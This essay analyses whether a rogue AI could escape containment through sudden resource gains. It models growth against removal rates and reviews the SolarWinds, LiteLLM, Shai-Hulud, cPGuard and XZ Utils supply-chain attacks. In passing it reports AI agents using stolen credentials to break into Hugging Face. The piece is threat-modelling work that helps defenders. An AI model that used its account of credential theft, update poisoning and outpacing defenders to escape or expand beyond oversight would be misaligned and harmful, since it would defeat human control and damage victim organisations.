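# Sudden resource gains from a single break-in, and what they mean for containing a rogue AI

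## Steady growth and sudden gains

In AI safety research, a rogue AI is an AI system that keeps operating outside the control of the people who built or deployed it. Containing one means finding the machines, accounts and money it uses and taking them away. How hard that would be depends largely on what the system can do unaided. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of potential dangers from advanced AI, lists the abilities a system would need to sustain itself: earning money to pay for its operations, acquiring more computing power, installing and maintaining copies of itself on new machines, and adapting when circumstances or security measures change.

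A rogue AI would probably start small. Suppose it has managed the early steps and runs on 0.001% of the world's AI computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the world total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, so this attacker would have the equivalent of about 150 H100s. Organisations that would want it gone control nearly all the rest. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the computing power it tracked at the end of 2025. The *defending majority* is the people, institutions and well-behaved AI systems that hold most resources and try to contain the attacker. The attacker's *foothold* is whatever it controls at a given moment: systems, accounts, money and computing power. Can a tiny foothold grow faster than the majority cuts it back?

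In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months (Gulf News, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, 2026). Sceptics objected that the models would be too big to move efficiently and would not find enough computing power (Cyprus Mail, *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet*, 2026). In October, Anthropic published experiments on small models and cheap household devices, an early attempt to show how such obstacles could be overcome. It argued that a network of hijacked devices, or botnet, could keep growing if each device infected enough others (The Korea Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*, 2026). Michael Bailey, who studies botnets at Georgia Tech, told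 Engadget for *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the right response looks much like ordinary security work, such as patching, isolation and good passwords. Nearly everyone in this exchange is arguing about rates, either how quickly such AI could spread or how well defenders could slow it down.

### Growth against removal

The simplest model of that contest has two numbers. Let g be the *growth rate*, the fraction by which the attacker enlarges its foothold in a month, and d the *removal rate*, the share of the foothold that defenders take away in a month. Then

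foothold next month = foothold this month × (1 + g) × (1 − d)

The foothold shrinks whenever (1 + g)(1 − d) is below 1. An attacker with $100,000 worth of resources and a monthly growth rate of 25% grows to $125,000 during the month. If defenders then remove 20%, it is back at $100,000. If they remove 30%, it ends the month with $87,500, and after a year at that rate it has about $20,000. If they remove only 10%, it ends the month with $112,500, and after a year it has about $411,000. The break-even removal rate is g/(1 + g), slightly less than the growth rate itself, because defenders remove a share of the enlarged foothold.

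Growth of this kind is *compounding*, meaning that each month's gain is proportional to what the attacker already holds. The model's results depend mostly on that assumption, and more elaborate versions also make it. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) treats a group of rogue AI agents as a biologist would treat an animal population. In its simplest case, each agent tries to add new agents by itself. An attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the agents is lost in the same interval. The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller, whatever its size.

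Group size starts to matter once the agents work together, because Crawley and Tanaka assume that larger groups succeed more often. They also assume that defenders remove a constant fraction of agents at every size, and that a success adds agents in proportion to the number already there. In their illustration, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need 20% to break even, so the group dies out. A group of more than about 463 of the same agents grows. The group of 16 shrinks on average, so it can't be expected to reach 463 gradually and would need a single large gain to get there. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not claim to know whether any real population is near such a threshold.

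Other work relies even more heavily on the growth rate. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models one attacker against one committed defender with smooth, deterministic dynamics, and calls the growth of the attacker's AI capability "the single number that decides which side of every threshold the system sits ...". In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario on the AI Alignment Forum, rogue AIs multiply exponentially from mid-2026 and number about 100,000 by November. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has also weighed growth against shutdown in its analysis of rogue replication.

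### Seventy-two months, or one step

An attacker can gain computing power without gaining a larger share of the world's total, because everyone else's computing power is growing too. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, or grew about 9.6% a month. An attacker whose computing power also tripled that year would have ended it with the same share it started with. To gain 10% a month on everyone else, it would have needed net growth of about 20.5% a month. If defenders were also removing 20% of its foothold each month, it would have needed to grow about 51% a month before removals.

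Grant the attacker that 10% anyway. Going from 0.001% to 1% means multiplying its share by 1,000, and the number of months this takes is ln(1,000)/ln(1.1), or about 72. The wait is sensitive to the rate:

| Monthly gain on everyone else | Time to go from 0.001% to 1% |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 142 months |
| 10% | about 72 months |
| 20% | about 38 months |
| 50% | about 17 months |
| 100% | about 10 months |

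With six years of warning, defenders would have ample time to notice the share growing, find the cause and raise the removal rate past break-even. Even with the attacker that doubles its share every month, they would have most of a year.

If a single break-in multiplies the foothold by 1,000, the attacker reaches 1% that day instead of after six years. Even a tenfold gain replaces two years of growth at 10% a month. A *jump* is a gain from one action that is many times larger than the attacker's foothold before it. Jumps are possible because the size of the gain depends on what the victim has, not on what the attacker already had.

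A jump is defined relative to what the attacker already has. Stealing $1 million is a thousandfold jump for an attacker with $1,000, but it adds only 1% for one with $100 million. Jumps should therefore be easiest for the smallest attackers, where they matter least to the balance of power, and a $1 million theft would barely make the news. The jump in the computing example, from 150 H100 equivalents to 150,000, is much larger in absolute terms, and it is hard to imagine anyone running that many stolen chips without the owner noticing. The thousandfold figure illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate of what a break-in would yield.

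### Reach, gain and loss

Reports of large break-ins tend to give a single large number, which may measure reach, gain or loss. *Reach* is the number of systems, or the value, that a compromise makes accessible, whether or not the attacker uses that access. *Conversion* is the work of turning access into something the attacker can keep and spend, such as money, computing power or further access. The *gain* is what the attacker ends up with. The *loss* is what the break-in costs the victims, including for investigation and repair.

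An invented example shows how much the three can differ. An attacker with a foothold worth $200,000 spends $50,000 of it breaking into a company that makes accounting software. Through that software it can enter the networks of 10,000 customer firms, which have $2 billion in their accounts. It can work through only 40 of them before someone notices, and it steals $6 million. Banks freeze and return $2 million. Money launderers keep half of the rest, leaving the attacker with $2 million. All 10,000 firms have to check their systems, at $15,000 each.

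| Quantity | Amount | Multiple of the $50,000 spent |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | $2 billion | 40,000 |
| Loss to the victims | $154 million | about 3,100 |
| Gain to the attacker | $2 million | 40 |

The *leverage ratio* is what an action yields divided by what the attacker put into it. Here it is 40, and the foothold has jumped nearly elevenfold, from $200,000 to $2.15 million. Using one of the larger figures in a growth model would overstate the attacker's progress by a factor of 77 or 1,000. The $2 million that the banks returned is a small example of *reversal*, in which defenders undo all or part of a jump, for instance by freezing stolen funds or revoking stolen keys.

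In real estimates, too, an AI can have many copies but little computing power. The Czech site Centrum.cz, in *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, reports Anthropic's estimate that a fleet of hijacked devices about the size of Kimwolf, an existing botnet, could hold roughly 133,000 copies of a small AI model. The fleet's combined computing power would be at most about 40 H100s, or roughly a quarter of the 0.001% share in the growth example.

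Victims' losses are an equally poor measure of an attacker's gains. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, separated the direct costs of crime from the indirect costs and from spending on defence. Clayton (2020), a co-author, later summarised the results per person as about 10 cents for "cybercrime" proper, as distinct from older frauds that had moved online, and roughly $100 for defence. Those figures are old and cover whole countries, so they can't be applied to a particular break-in, but they suggest that criminals gain only a small fraction of what society pays because of them.

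### Suppliers, updates, credentials and pooled funds

Jumps need a place where a little effort opens access to a lot, and the best-documented cases involve only a few such places.

A *software supplier* is a company, or sometimes a few volunteers, whose program runs inside other organisations. A firm might buy its network monitoring tool from one company and its payroll system from another, and each of those products contains components from dozens of other sources. Many of these programs need broad permissions to work, so customers end up trusting anyone who can change the supplier's code. In a *supply-chain compromise*, the attacker breaks into a supplier and uses its product to get into the customers' systems. This happened to the network-software company SolarWinds, and it nearly happened through XZ Utils, a small compression tool included in many operating systems.

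An *automatic update* is the usual delivery route. The program on the customer's machine periodically contacts the supplier's server, downloads the new version and installs it, often before anyone at the customer has looked at it. The machine typically checks a digital signature, which establishes that the update came from the supplier but not that it is harmless. Customers install updates quickly because waiting leaves them exposed to flaws that attackers may already know about. But a problem at the supplier then reaches all of its customers at about the same time. In 2024 a faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks, news outlets and government offices, according to Gulf News. The reach and losses were enormous, but there was no attacker to gain anything from them.

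A *credential* is anything a computer accepts as proof that a person or program is allowed access, such as a password, a cryptographic key, or the long string of characters one program sends another when requesting a service. The computer checks only the credential, not who is using it, so a thief gets all the owner's rights. Because the thief takes a copy, the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. One stolen credential can also lead to others, since a company's servers often store the keys to its other servers. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Once owners know a credential has been stolen, they can usually cancel it in minutes.

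An exchange's *pooled funds* are the closest thing on the list to cash. A cryptocurrency exchange is a company where people buy, sell and store digital currencies such as Bitcoin. It generally keeps customers' deposits together in a fairly small number of its own wallets and records in an internal ledger how much belongs to whom. A secret key controls each wallet, and anyone who can obtain a valid signature from that key can send the contents elsewhere. No central authority can cancel the payment afterwards, so exchanges keep much of the money offline and require several people to approve large transfers. An attacker who gets past these precautions has very little left to do to make the money usable, apart from disguising its origin before other companies freeze it.

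### Two claims

The worry about sudden gains rests on two separate claims, and the evidence could bear out one without the other.

**Jumps are common enough to matter.** Testing this claim requires knowing how often an attacker that started with little kept a gain many times its original resources, after losses to launderers, frozen funds and cancelled keys. A list of large break-ins isn't enough, because a $100 million theft by a state hacking unit with years of funding may not be a jump. The resources spent on failed attempts also count, but failures rarely become public.

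Sudden gains can make average growth rates misleading. A windfall every few years can be included in the average g, but the result may not describe any actual month, because in most months nothing unusual happens and in one the foothold grows a hundredfold. A defender who set the removal rate by watching the quiet months would have set it too low. However, a large theft is hard to hide, and defenders who ignored a small foothold may go after a big one with much more force. Comparing g and d still works, more or less, if they can take back most of the gain within days, but not if the attacker can use it to get further access before they react.

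## How one supplier's compromise spreads to its customers

SolarWinds, a software company in Texas, sells a program called Orion that IT departments use to monitor their networks. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in routine Orion updates, which SolarWinds unknowingly sent to its customers. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and Russia denied involvement. The attackers might have been able to reach roughly 18,000 customers, a figure many news reports gave as the number hacked. Investigators later estimated how many customers the attackers did break into, so the case allows an unusually good comparison between the access they could have gained and the access they did gain.

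### From 300,000 customers to about 100

On 14 December 2020, the day after the news broke, SolarWinds told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that about 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used Orion. It believed fewer than 18,000 might have installed a tainted version (KrebsOnSecurity, 2020). Two months later, deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger said the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor*, 2021).

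| Stage | Organisations | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds customers | more than 300,000 | |
| Orion users | about 33,000 | about 11% |
| May have installed the tainted update | fewer than 18,000 | at most 55% |
| Pursued by the attackers | about 109 | about 0.6% |

In May 2021 SolarWinds estimated the last figure at fewer than 100 customers. It also explained that the 18,000 were customers whose downloads appeared in its records. Some of them never installed the update, and others installed it on servers with no internet connection, where the malicious code could not contact its makers. From a sample of internet traffic records, the company concluded that only a very small proportion of the remaining servers communicated with the machine the attackers used to control their code.

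SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number, and it can't observe the true one directly because Orion runs on customers' own machines. It acknowledged in an annual report that it could not determine exactly how many customers had installed the update or how many the attackers had compromised. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also had evidence that the same attackers got into some networks without using Orion, according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Neuberger's total may include those victims, while the SolarWinds estimate leaves them out. Early reports had put the total above 250, according to SecurityWeek's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector*. These differences matter little here, because even 250 would be only 1.4% of 18,000.

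### Why the attackers left the rest alone

The update gave the attackers a way in, but people had to carry out the rest of the attack. SolarWinds wrote in its first filing, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020), that it had been advised the attack was probably "targeted and manual". The tainted software sent the attackers a brief profile of each network it reached, and they chose their targets from those profiles. Adam Meyers, who led the forensic work for the security company CrowdStrike, explained in NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* that when attackers break into so many networks at once, it is hard for them to decide which to exploit first.

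The Orion server at Palo Alto Networks, one of the affected customers, made contact with the attackers on 29 September 2020, and nothing harmful followed that day. Six days later the attackers tried to go further, and the company's security software blocked them. The gap is consistent with a team working through a list of victims, although the attackers may have waited on purpose.

The SVR is a spy agency, and most of the 18,000 organisations presumably had nothing it wanted to read. The ones it pursued included the Treasury, Justice and Energy departments, Microsoft, Intel and Cisco. A thief who wanted money would have chosen different targets and might have found many more of the networks worthwhile. A growth model therefore shouldn't apply the 0.6% in the table to supply-chain compromises in general.

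The need for stealth also limited how many networks the attackers pursued. Every network they entered gave one more security team a chance to notice them, and a single team could expose the whole operation. Suppose, for illustration, that each pursued network has a 1% chance of exposing the attackers. An attacker who pursues 100 networks then has about a 37% chance of staying hidden (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). With 1,000 networks, the chance falls to about 0.004%. In the real operation, one of about 109 pursued organisations exposed the attackers, though a single case is weak evidence about the odds.

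An AI attacker might need fewer people, because copies of it could work on many networks at the same time. But it would need computing power to run those copies, which a small attacker doesn't have at the start, and the copies would still set off alarms.

Attackers who don't care about being noticed can use all the access they gain. In 2017 Russia's military intelligence agency sabotaged an update of a widely used Ukrainian program, and the resulting attack, NotPetya, destroyed data on thousands of networks. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in CBS News' *SolarWinds* that it damaged more than 10% of Ukraine's computers in a single day. NotPetya caused enormous losses, but it added little or nothing to the agency's foothold, because the agency could not use the computers it had wrecked.

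Ordinary criminals also break into suppliers to reach their customers, on a smaller scale. The Hacker News reported that a group using the Qilin ransomware broke into a single South Korean company that managed IT for others and stole more than a million files from 28 victims, many of them financial firms. This attack looks more like the invented accounting-software example than SolarWinds does, because the attackers wanted money and had to extort it from one victim at a time.

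### Two years inside, two days to switch off

SolarWinds first dated the break-in to 4 September 2019, as KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported. It later found that the intruders had been using stolen credentials inside the company for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could alter Orion. That puts their arrival in January 2019 at the latest. They shipped the working version of their code in updates between March and June 2020, and nobody exposed them until December. They spent at least 14 months preparing and then had about nine months of access to customers.

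The attackers' reach grew gradually even after the tainted updates went out. Unit 42 searched its logs for signs of infected servers trying to contact the attackers. The traffic began in April, peaked in July and then trailed off. Unit 42 thought customers might have been slow to install the update but couldn't be sure.

There were several chances to catch the attackers earlier:

- In July 2020 Steven Adair, founder of the security company Volexity, traced suspicious activity at a client to what he thought might be a bad SolarWinds update. He cleaned up the client's systems but felt he had too little evidence to tell SolarWinds.
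- In October Palo Alto Networks did tell SolarWinds about the intrusion it had blocked. The two companies couldn't find the cause, and SolarWinds closed the case.
- The Justice Department also contacted SolarWinds about a suspicious file, according to the *Wired* investigation quoted in beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*. SolarWinds engineers found no flaw in their code, and after some weeks the conversation stopped.

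Each of these organisations had seen part of a large operation and took it for a small, local problem. Three teams noticed something, but the attackers kept their access everywhere else, so counting detections alone would overstate how well the defence worked.

FireEye, a security company, finally made the connection. In November 2020 a member of its security staff noticed that an employee had two phones registered for logging in and called him. He had registered only one. FireEye then found that intruders had stolen the tools it uses to test its clients' defences. After weeks of looking for their way in, it took apart the Orion software. It called SolarWinds on Saturday 12 December, and the news was public the next day. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told CBS News that the company would never have found the malicious code if investigating break-ins weren't its business.

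The malicious code regularly contacted a particular internet address, and the defenders quickly made use of this. By 15 December Microsoft and its partners controlled the address, and FireEye had worked out a reply that would make the code shut itself down. In effect, they had a *kill switch* for every copy that was still calling in. FireEye warned in KrebsOnSecurity (2020) that the switch would not remove the attackers from networks where they had already set up other ways in, which they had done quickly in the cases it had seen.

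In about two days, the defenders took away most of the attackers' reach at thousands of organisations simultaneously, but they reversed very little of the gain. In the networks they pursued, the attackers had gone after the systems that check who is allowed to log in, which Neuberger called the hardest part to clean up. At some victims they had stolen what they needed to create valid logins. In February 2021 Smith said that the attacks were almost certainly continuing. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, told CBS News that the only way to be completely sure was to get rid of the hardware.

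The growth model therefore can't describe the defence with a single removal rate. The attackers lost their unused access almost at once, but the access they had used took months to find and remove. An attacker that expects a kill switch has a reason to use its access quickly, but doing so brings the detection risks that the SVR avoided by moving slowly.

### How many engineers?

To judge whether SolarWinds was a jump, we need to know what resources the attackers put in. The most commonly cited figure is 1,000 engineers, which comes from Smith. He told CBS News that Microsoft had estimated, from everything it had seen, how many engineers had probably worked on the attacks, and that the answer was "certainly more than 1,000". On 23 February 2021 he told a Senate committee it was "at least a thousand very skilled, capable engineers", according to Route Fifty's *At least 1,000 engineers worked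 on supply chain hack, tech exec says* (2021).

Microsoft reached its figure by estimating how much work went into each attack and asking its own engineers, according to a post by the reporter Joseph Cox quoted in Errata Security (2021). The estimate was based on studying the results of the attacks, with no information from inside the SVR. Errata Security thought the real figure was probably below 100, relying on its own rather convenient rule of thumb that a large company needs about ten times as much effort as others to replicate anything.

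Neither number accounts for how long anyone worked. An engineer who spent a week on one component counts the same as one who spent two years inside other people's networks, so turning a headcount into a cost requires further guesses. The attackers used about nine engineers for each organisation they pursued if there were 1,000 engineers, and about one if there were 100. For a criminal group paying its staff, that difference could decide whether the operation made money.

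The code was small. CBS News counted 4,032 lines among the millions in Orion, and Meyers said the piece CrowdStrike isolated was 3,500 lines long. The two counts may cover different parts. Jon Miller, whose company builds cyber weapons for US intelligence agencies, said that he makes more sophisticated things but that the scope impressed him. A program of that size doesn't obviously need 1,000 people, but much of the effort may have gone into staying hidden for two years and working through about 109 networks by hand.

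The attackers' access jumped from one supplier to about 109 organisations. But the SVR already had a large staff, state funding and presumably plenty of other operations, so the break-in probably did not increase its total resources many times over. It gained mostly information, such as emails, court documents and some of Microsoft's source code. A spy agency values these for their own sake, but a rogue AI trying to pay for computing power would have to find a buyer for them or use them to get into something else.

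Many of the companies on Neuberger's list made technology products, and investigators worried that the attackers could use those products for further intrusions. Meyers found that the tool for altering Orion could be reconfigured for other companies' software. SolarWinds checked more than 70 of its other products and did not find the malicious code in any of them. On the public evidence, the Orion compromise spread in a single step from one supplier to many customers, although it could have started a chain of further compromises.

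### Trivy and LiteLLM

In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with LiteLLM, apparently using credentials it had stolen through an earlier compromise of Trivy, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*. LiteLLM is a free tool that connects applications to AI models, and Trivy is a program that scans software for known security flaws. The tainted versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of software components.

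That was long enough to reach a great many machines, because most downloads are automated. Software companies use *build pipelines*, systems that fetch components, assemble them into a product, test it and release it. A pipeline may run many times a day, often without anyone checking each component. The attackers wanted the credentials that a pipeline holds to do its work, such as keys to cloud accounts, code repositories and AI services.

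CloudSEK, a security company, counted more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines as exposed, but stressed that exposure did not prove compromise. If all the pipelines belonged to those organisations, each would have about 174 on average, so the pipeline count is a poor guide to the number of possible victims. The attack exposed fewer organisations than SolarWinds, where up to 18,000 customers downloaded the tainted update, although CloudSEK called it the largest supply-chain attack ever. SolarWinds investigators later counted the networks that the attackers had entered, whereas CloudSEK's figures cover only exposure and are comparable to the 18,000.

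The SVR's staff had to choose a network, enter it and look around while the tainted software was still working. In the LiteLLM case, software copied the credentials automatically, and the thieves could sort through them afterwards. A shortage of staff delays the use of stolen credentials but does not prevent it, as long as the credentials still work. Stealth also matters less, because the theft is over before anyone reacts.

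The attack was a chain of at least two compromises. From Trivy, the attackers needed only the credentials to publish a new version of LiteLLM. LiteLLM then gave them a chance to steal thousands of other credentials, any of which might let them publish another popular package. How much the attackers gain at each step depends on whose credentials they steal, so a thousand may yield nothing further or may include one that lets them compromise another supplier.

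Some stolen keys also give a thief computing power directly. Unit 42 has found criminals reselling access to AI models through stolen keys, and some companies ran up millions of dollars in charges before anyone noticed, Business Standard reported. A rogue AI with such a key would need almost no time to convert what it stole into computing power, though its access might last only until the company noticed the charges.

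Removing the tainted package stopped new infections after about 40 minutes, but CloudSEK still considered the campaign active in August. The attackers kept their copies of the credentials and could use each one until its owner cancelled it or it expired.

### Packages that spread themselves

TeamPCP's people presumably chose which supplier to attack next, but the Shai-Hulud programs of 2025 spread without anyone making that choice. They were *worms*, programs that copy themselves from one victim to the next, and they spread through npm, the main public library of components for the JavaScript programming language. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm stole the credentials on that developer's machine. It then published new versions of the developer's own packages that contained the worm, and anyone who installed those could become the next victim.

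The second wave, in November 2025, affected more than 800 packages and 27,000 code repositories, according to The Hacker News. One victim, the software company Trigger.dev, traced the break-in to a single engineer who had installed an infected package. The attackers used the stolen credentials to get into the company's account on GitHub, where it keeps its code.

This growth compounds, because every infected package is a new source of infection. It is less smooth than in the earlier examples, because some packages have a handful of users and others have millions. A worm can spread slowly for a while and then make an enormous jump when it infects one popular package.

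This kind of growth also has limits. The operator of a package library can delete infected versions for everyone and block the accounts that publish them, so the removal rate could be very high. A worm built for one library also may not be able to spread through another, and PyPI's managers said the November wave had not affected them. Crawley and Tanaka's model would not capture either limit because it uses fixed rates of success and removal. In the real case, the rates changed within days as defenders reacted.

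As with SolarWinds, the first count overstated what the worm's theft was worth to an attacker. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, found 294,842 instances of stolen secrets, of which 33,185 were distinct. About 11% of the distinct secrets, or 3,760, still worked on 27 November. They included keys to Amazon's cloud services, to GitHub and to AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A thief may have gained less from this set than 3,760 working secrets would suggest, because several may have belonged to one owner and some give very little access. That is still a large number for a program that spread from victim to victim without anyone directing it.

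### Ten hours from first probe to fake update

The cPGuard case is probably the closest of these to a small attacker suddenly gaining resources. cPGuard is OPSShield's security program for web hosting servers. On 2 November 2026 an attacker uploaded fake updates to the company's storage. Over about the next 70 minutes, roughly 2,950 customer servers installed one and ran it with full administrator rights, according to Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*. The fake update collected passwords and keys and left a hidden way back in. The attacker had also taken contact details and scrambled passwords for about 7,900 customers from the company's billing system.

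About ten hours earlier, the attacker had started with a false identity and a free trial account. The SVR took at least 14 months, roughly a thousand times as long, between first gaining access to SolarWinds and producing its first working update. This comparison makes the cPGuard attacker look more impressive than it was, because it was targeting a far smaller company and made no lasting effort to hide. OPSShield attributed the speed to AI tools that let attackers read unfamiliar code and write custom programs in hours instead of weeks. That's plausible, but speed alone does not prove that this attacker used AI. OPSShield still did not know how the attacker had obtained the key to its update storage.

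Not every customer's server installed the fake update, because cPGuard checks for new versions at intervals. Suppose each server checks once every T hours, at a random time. A tainted update that stays up for W hours then reaches a share W/T of the servers, up to a maximum of all of them. With a window of 70 minutes, that comes to:

- all of the servers if they check every hour
- about 19% if they check every six hours
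- about 5% if they check once a day

Halving the window halves the reach in the last two cases. Slower updates would therefore have protected most customers here, but they also leave customers exposed for longer to flaws that a genuine update fixes. A 40-minute window could matter so much with LiteLLM for the same reason, since busy pipelines download components all the time.

As far as anyone has reported, the compromise spread only once, from a single supplier's storage to nearly 3,000 servers. It could spread further, because the stolen files included keys to other machines and to cloud storage, and the attacker had already logged in to some of the servers by hand. How much the attacker gained in resources is unknown. An attacker who keeps control of 2,950 hosting servers could use them to send spam or attack other machines, but hosting servers seldom contain AI chips, so they would add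 little to a foothold measured in H100s.

OPSShield revoked the stolen storage key, deleted the copies of its servers that the attacker had made, and released a clean update that removes the hidden access. Like the attacker, it used an update because updates reach every customer who is still connected. If the attacker had logged in to a customer's server by hand, OPSShield advised rebuilding that server from a backup made before November. The company soon began reversing its own part of the damage, but it couldn't replace its customers' passwords and keys.

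### How long stolen keys keep working

Cancelling a stolen key is quick, but the owner may take a long time to learn of the theft. The intruders at SolarWinds worked with stolen credentials for at least nine months before they tested their code. After the LiteLLM compromise, CloudSEK warned that copied credentials can stay usable for weeks or months unless their owners replace them and investigate what the thieves did in the meantime. This warning is not a measurement of how long the keys taken in March lasted.

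GitGuardian's count comes closer to measuring how long stolen secrets keep working, but it covers only one day, 27 November, when 11% still worked. Some of the other 89% had probably expired before the worm copied them, so they can't all count as successes for the defenders. Finding a typical lifetime would require checking the same secrets repeatedly after the theft. Even that might not be very informative, because if a thief needs only one working secret to continue a chain of break-ins, the slowest owner to react matters more than the typical one.

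Owners may also hesitate because cancelling a credential can break things that depend on it. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* reports that in April 2021, four months after learning of the attack, SolarWinds replaced the digital certificate it uses to sign its applications. Cancelling such a certificate can make customers' machines treat the company's genuine software as suspect. Replacing an ordinary cloud key is much easier, but someone first has to find every program that uses it.

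The SolarWinds kill switch worked so well because all the infected servers called the same address, which a few companies could take over. Stolen keys have no such common point, so after the LiteLLM theft, more than 2,500 organisations each had to find out that they might be affected, work out which keys their pipelines had held, and replace them. The companies that issue the keys could cancel many at once if they knew which ones the thieves had, but the thieves have no reason to tell them.

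## The XZ Utils near miss and the work behind a sudden gain

Outsiders can only guess how much preparation the SolarWinds attack took, because the attackers worked out of sight, but much of the preparation for the XZ Utils attack is on public record. XZ Utils is *open source*, meaning that anyone can read its code and propose changes. The project's dated records of changes and discussions show more than two years of work by a contributor called "Jia Tan", which ended with a *backdoor*, a hidden way into other people's computers. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or a team.

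### From first patch to discovery

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, deciding which changes went in and when to release a new version. He described the work as an unpaid hobby, and by 2022 he was struggling to keep up, partly for health reasons. Most of the dates below come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Tan sends a first, harmless patch to the project's mailing list |
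| 7 February 2022 | Collin accepts Tan's first change |
| April to June 2022 | People with no other known presence online complain about slow progress and press Collin to share control |
| 29 June 2022 | Collin calls Tan "practically a co-maintainer already" |
| 30 December 2022 | Tan adds changes directly, without going through Collin |
| 18 March 2023 | Tan publishes a release for the first time |
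| 24 February 2024 | Tan publishes version 5.6.0, the first with the backdoor |
| 9 March 2024 | Tan publishes version 5.6.1, with a revised backdoor |
| 27 March 2024 | Andres Freund writes to the security team at Debian, a version of Linux |
| 29 March 2024 | Freund warns the public |

Tan prepared for about 28 months, and the tainted versions lasted 34 days before the warning.

Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident after noticing that logging in to some of his Debian machines used too much processing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the tainted version and 0.299 seconds without it. He first suspected Debian's package, then traced the problem to XZ Utils itself.

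An earlier sign had appeared on 4 March, when a tool that checks programs for memory errors began reporting faults in the new version on Red Hat's systems. Tan passed them off as an ordinary bug and fixed them in 5.6.1. Richard Jones, a Red Hat engineer whom Tan had been emailing to ask for an update, wrote that even someone who spent days inspecting the release would very probably have missed the backdoor, because Tan had hidden it so well.

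### Who had it, and who was about to

A Linux *distribution* is a complete operating system assembled from thousands of separately written programs. Distributions usually put new versions of these programs into test editions first, and only later into the stable editions that most servers run. When Freund raised the alarm, the tainted versions were mainly in test editions, according to *Critical Vulnerability in XZ Utils* (2024), an advisory from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. The table combines the advisory's list with exposure dates from the security company Rapid7 (2024).

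| Distribution | Situation in late March 2024 |
|---|---|
| Debian | In the testing, unstable and experimental editions |
| Fedora | In the Fedora 40 beta and the development edition, Rawhide |
| openSUSE | In two continuously updated editions, from 7 to 28 March |
| Kali | On machines updated between 26 and 29 March |
| Arch | Included, but Arch lacks the link to the login program that the backdoor needed |
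| Ubuntu 24.04 | Not in the daily test images, but available as a proposed update |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux | Not included |

Ubuntu 24.04, a long-term support release due in April, probably came closest to carrying the backdoor into wide use. On 28 March, the day before the public warning, Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt version 5.6.1. OMG! Ubuntu reported that the tainted versions had already reached Ubuntu's proposed updates. Canonical (2024), the company behind Ubuntu, said in *Noble Numbat Beta delayed* that it would rebuild every package made since 26 February and delay the beta by a week.

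The XZ Utils backdoor was further from reaching Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which many companies use on their servers, than some accounts suggest. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier on Security, 2024) that it was discovered weeks before it would have entered both Debian and Red Hat Linux. But a developer, pbonzini (2024), commenting on the article *How the XZ backdoor works*, said that Red Hat seldom moves an existing edition to a new version of a package like this one. If so, the backdoored version, 5.6.1, would not have arrived until the next major edition, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.

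The backdoor was also at risk from a change unrelated to security. The backdoor could reach the login program only because a component called systemd loaded XZ Utils. On 5 March, systemd's developers accepted a change that appears to have broken this connection, as part of an effort to reduce the number of other programs systemd depends on. Distributions that adopted the newer systemd would have disabled the backdoor without knowing it existed.

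### How the project changed hands

*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examines Tan's rise within the project using 1,020 changes to the code, 2,944 recorded events on GitHub and 307 mailing-list messages. Przymus and Durieux used software to sort 91,263 changed lines into code, documentation, tests and translations, and read the discussions by hand to classify what each person was doing.

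They divide the attack into five phases. In the first, Tan submitted small patches and reviewed other people's code. In the second, during 2022, Tan contributed more regularly while the pressure on Collin was building. Eight new people joined the mailing list in that phase, on top of 29 earlier users, and six of the eight were never active again. In the third, Tan moved the project to GitHub, which gave Tan ownership of its new repository, and took over most of the maintenance. The fourth began in June 2023 with a technical change that appeared useful, and the malicious code came in the fifth, in early 2024.

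Only eight changes, less than 1% of those in the dataset, were malicious. Most of Tan's contribution was documentation and translation, which attracted little scrutiny and kept Tan visibly busy. Przymus and Durieux suspect Tan used automatic translation, because the translations covered so many languages. By the end, Tan was answering users' questions, announcing releases and doing much of the work that had worn Collin out.

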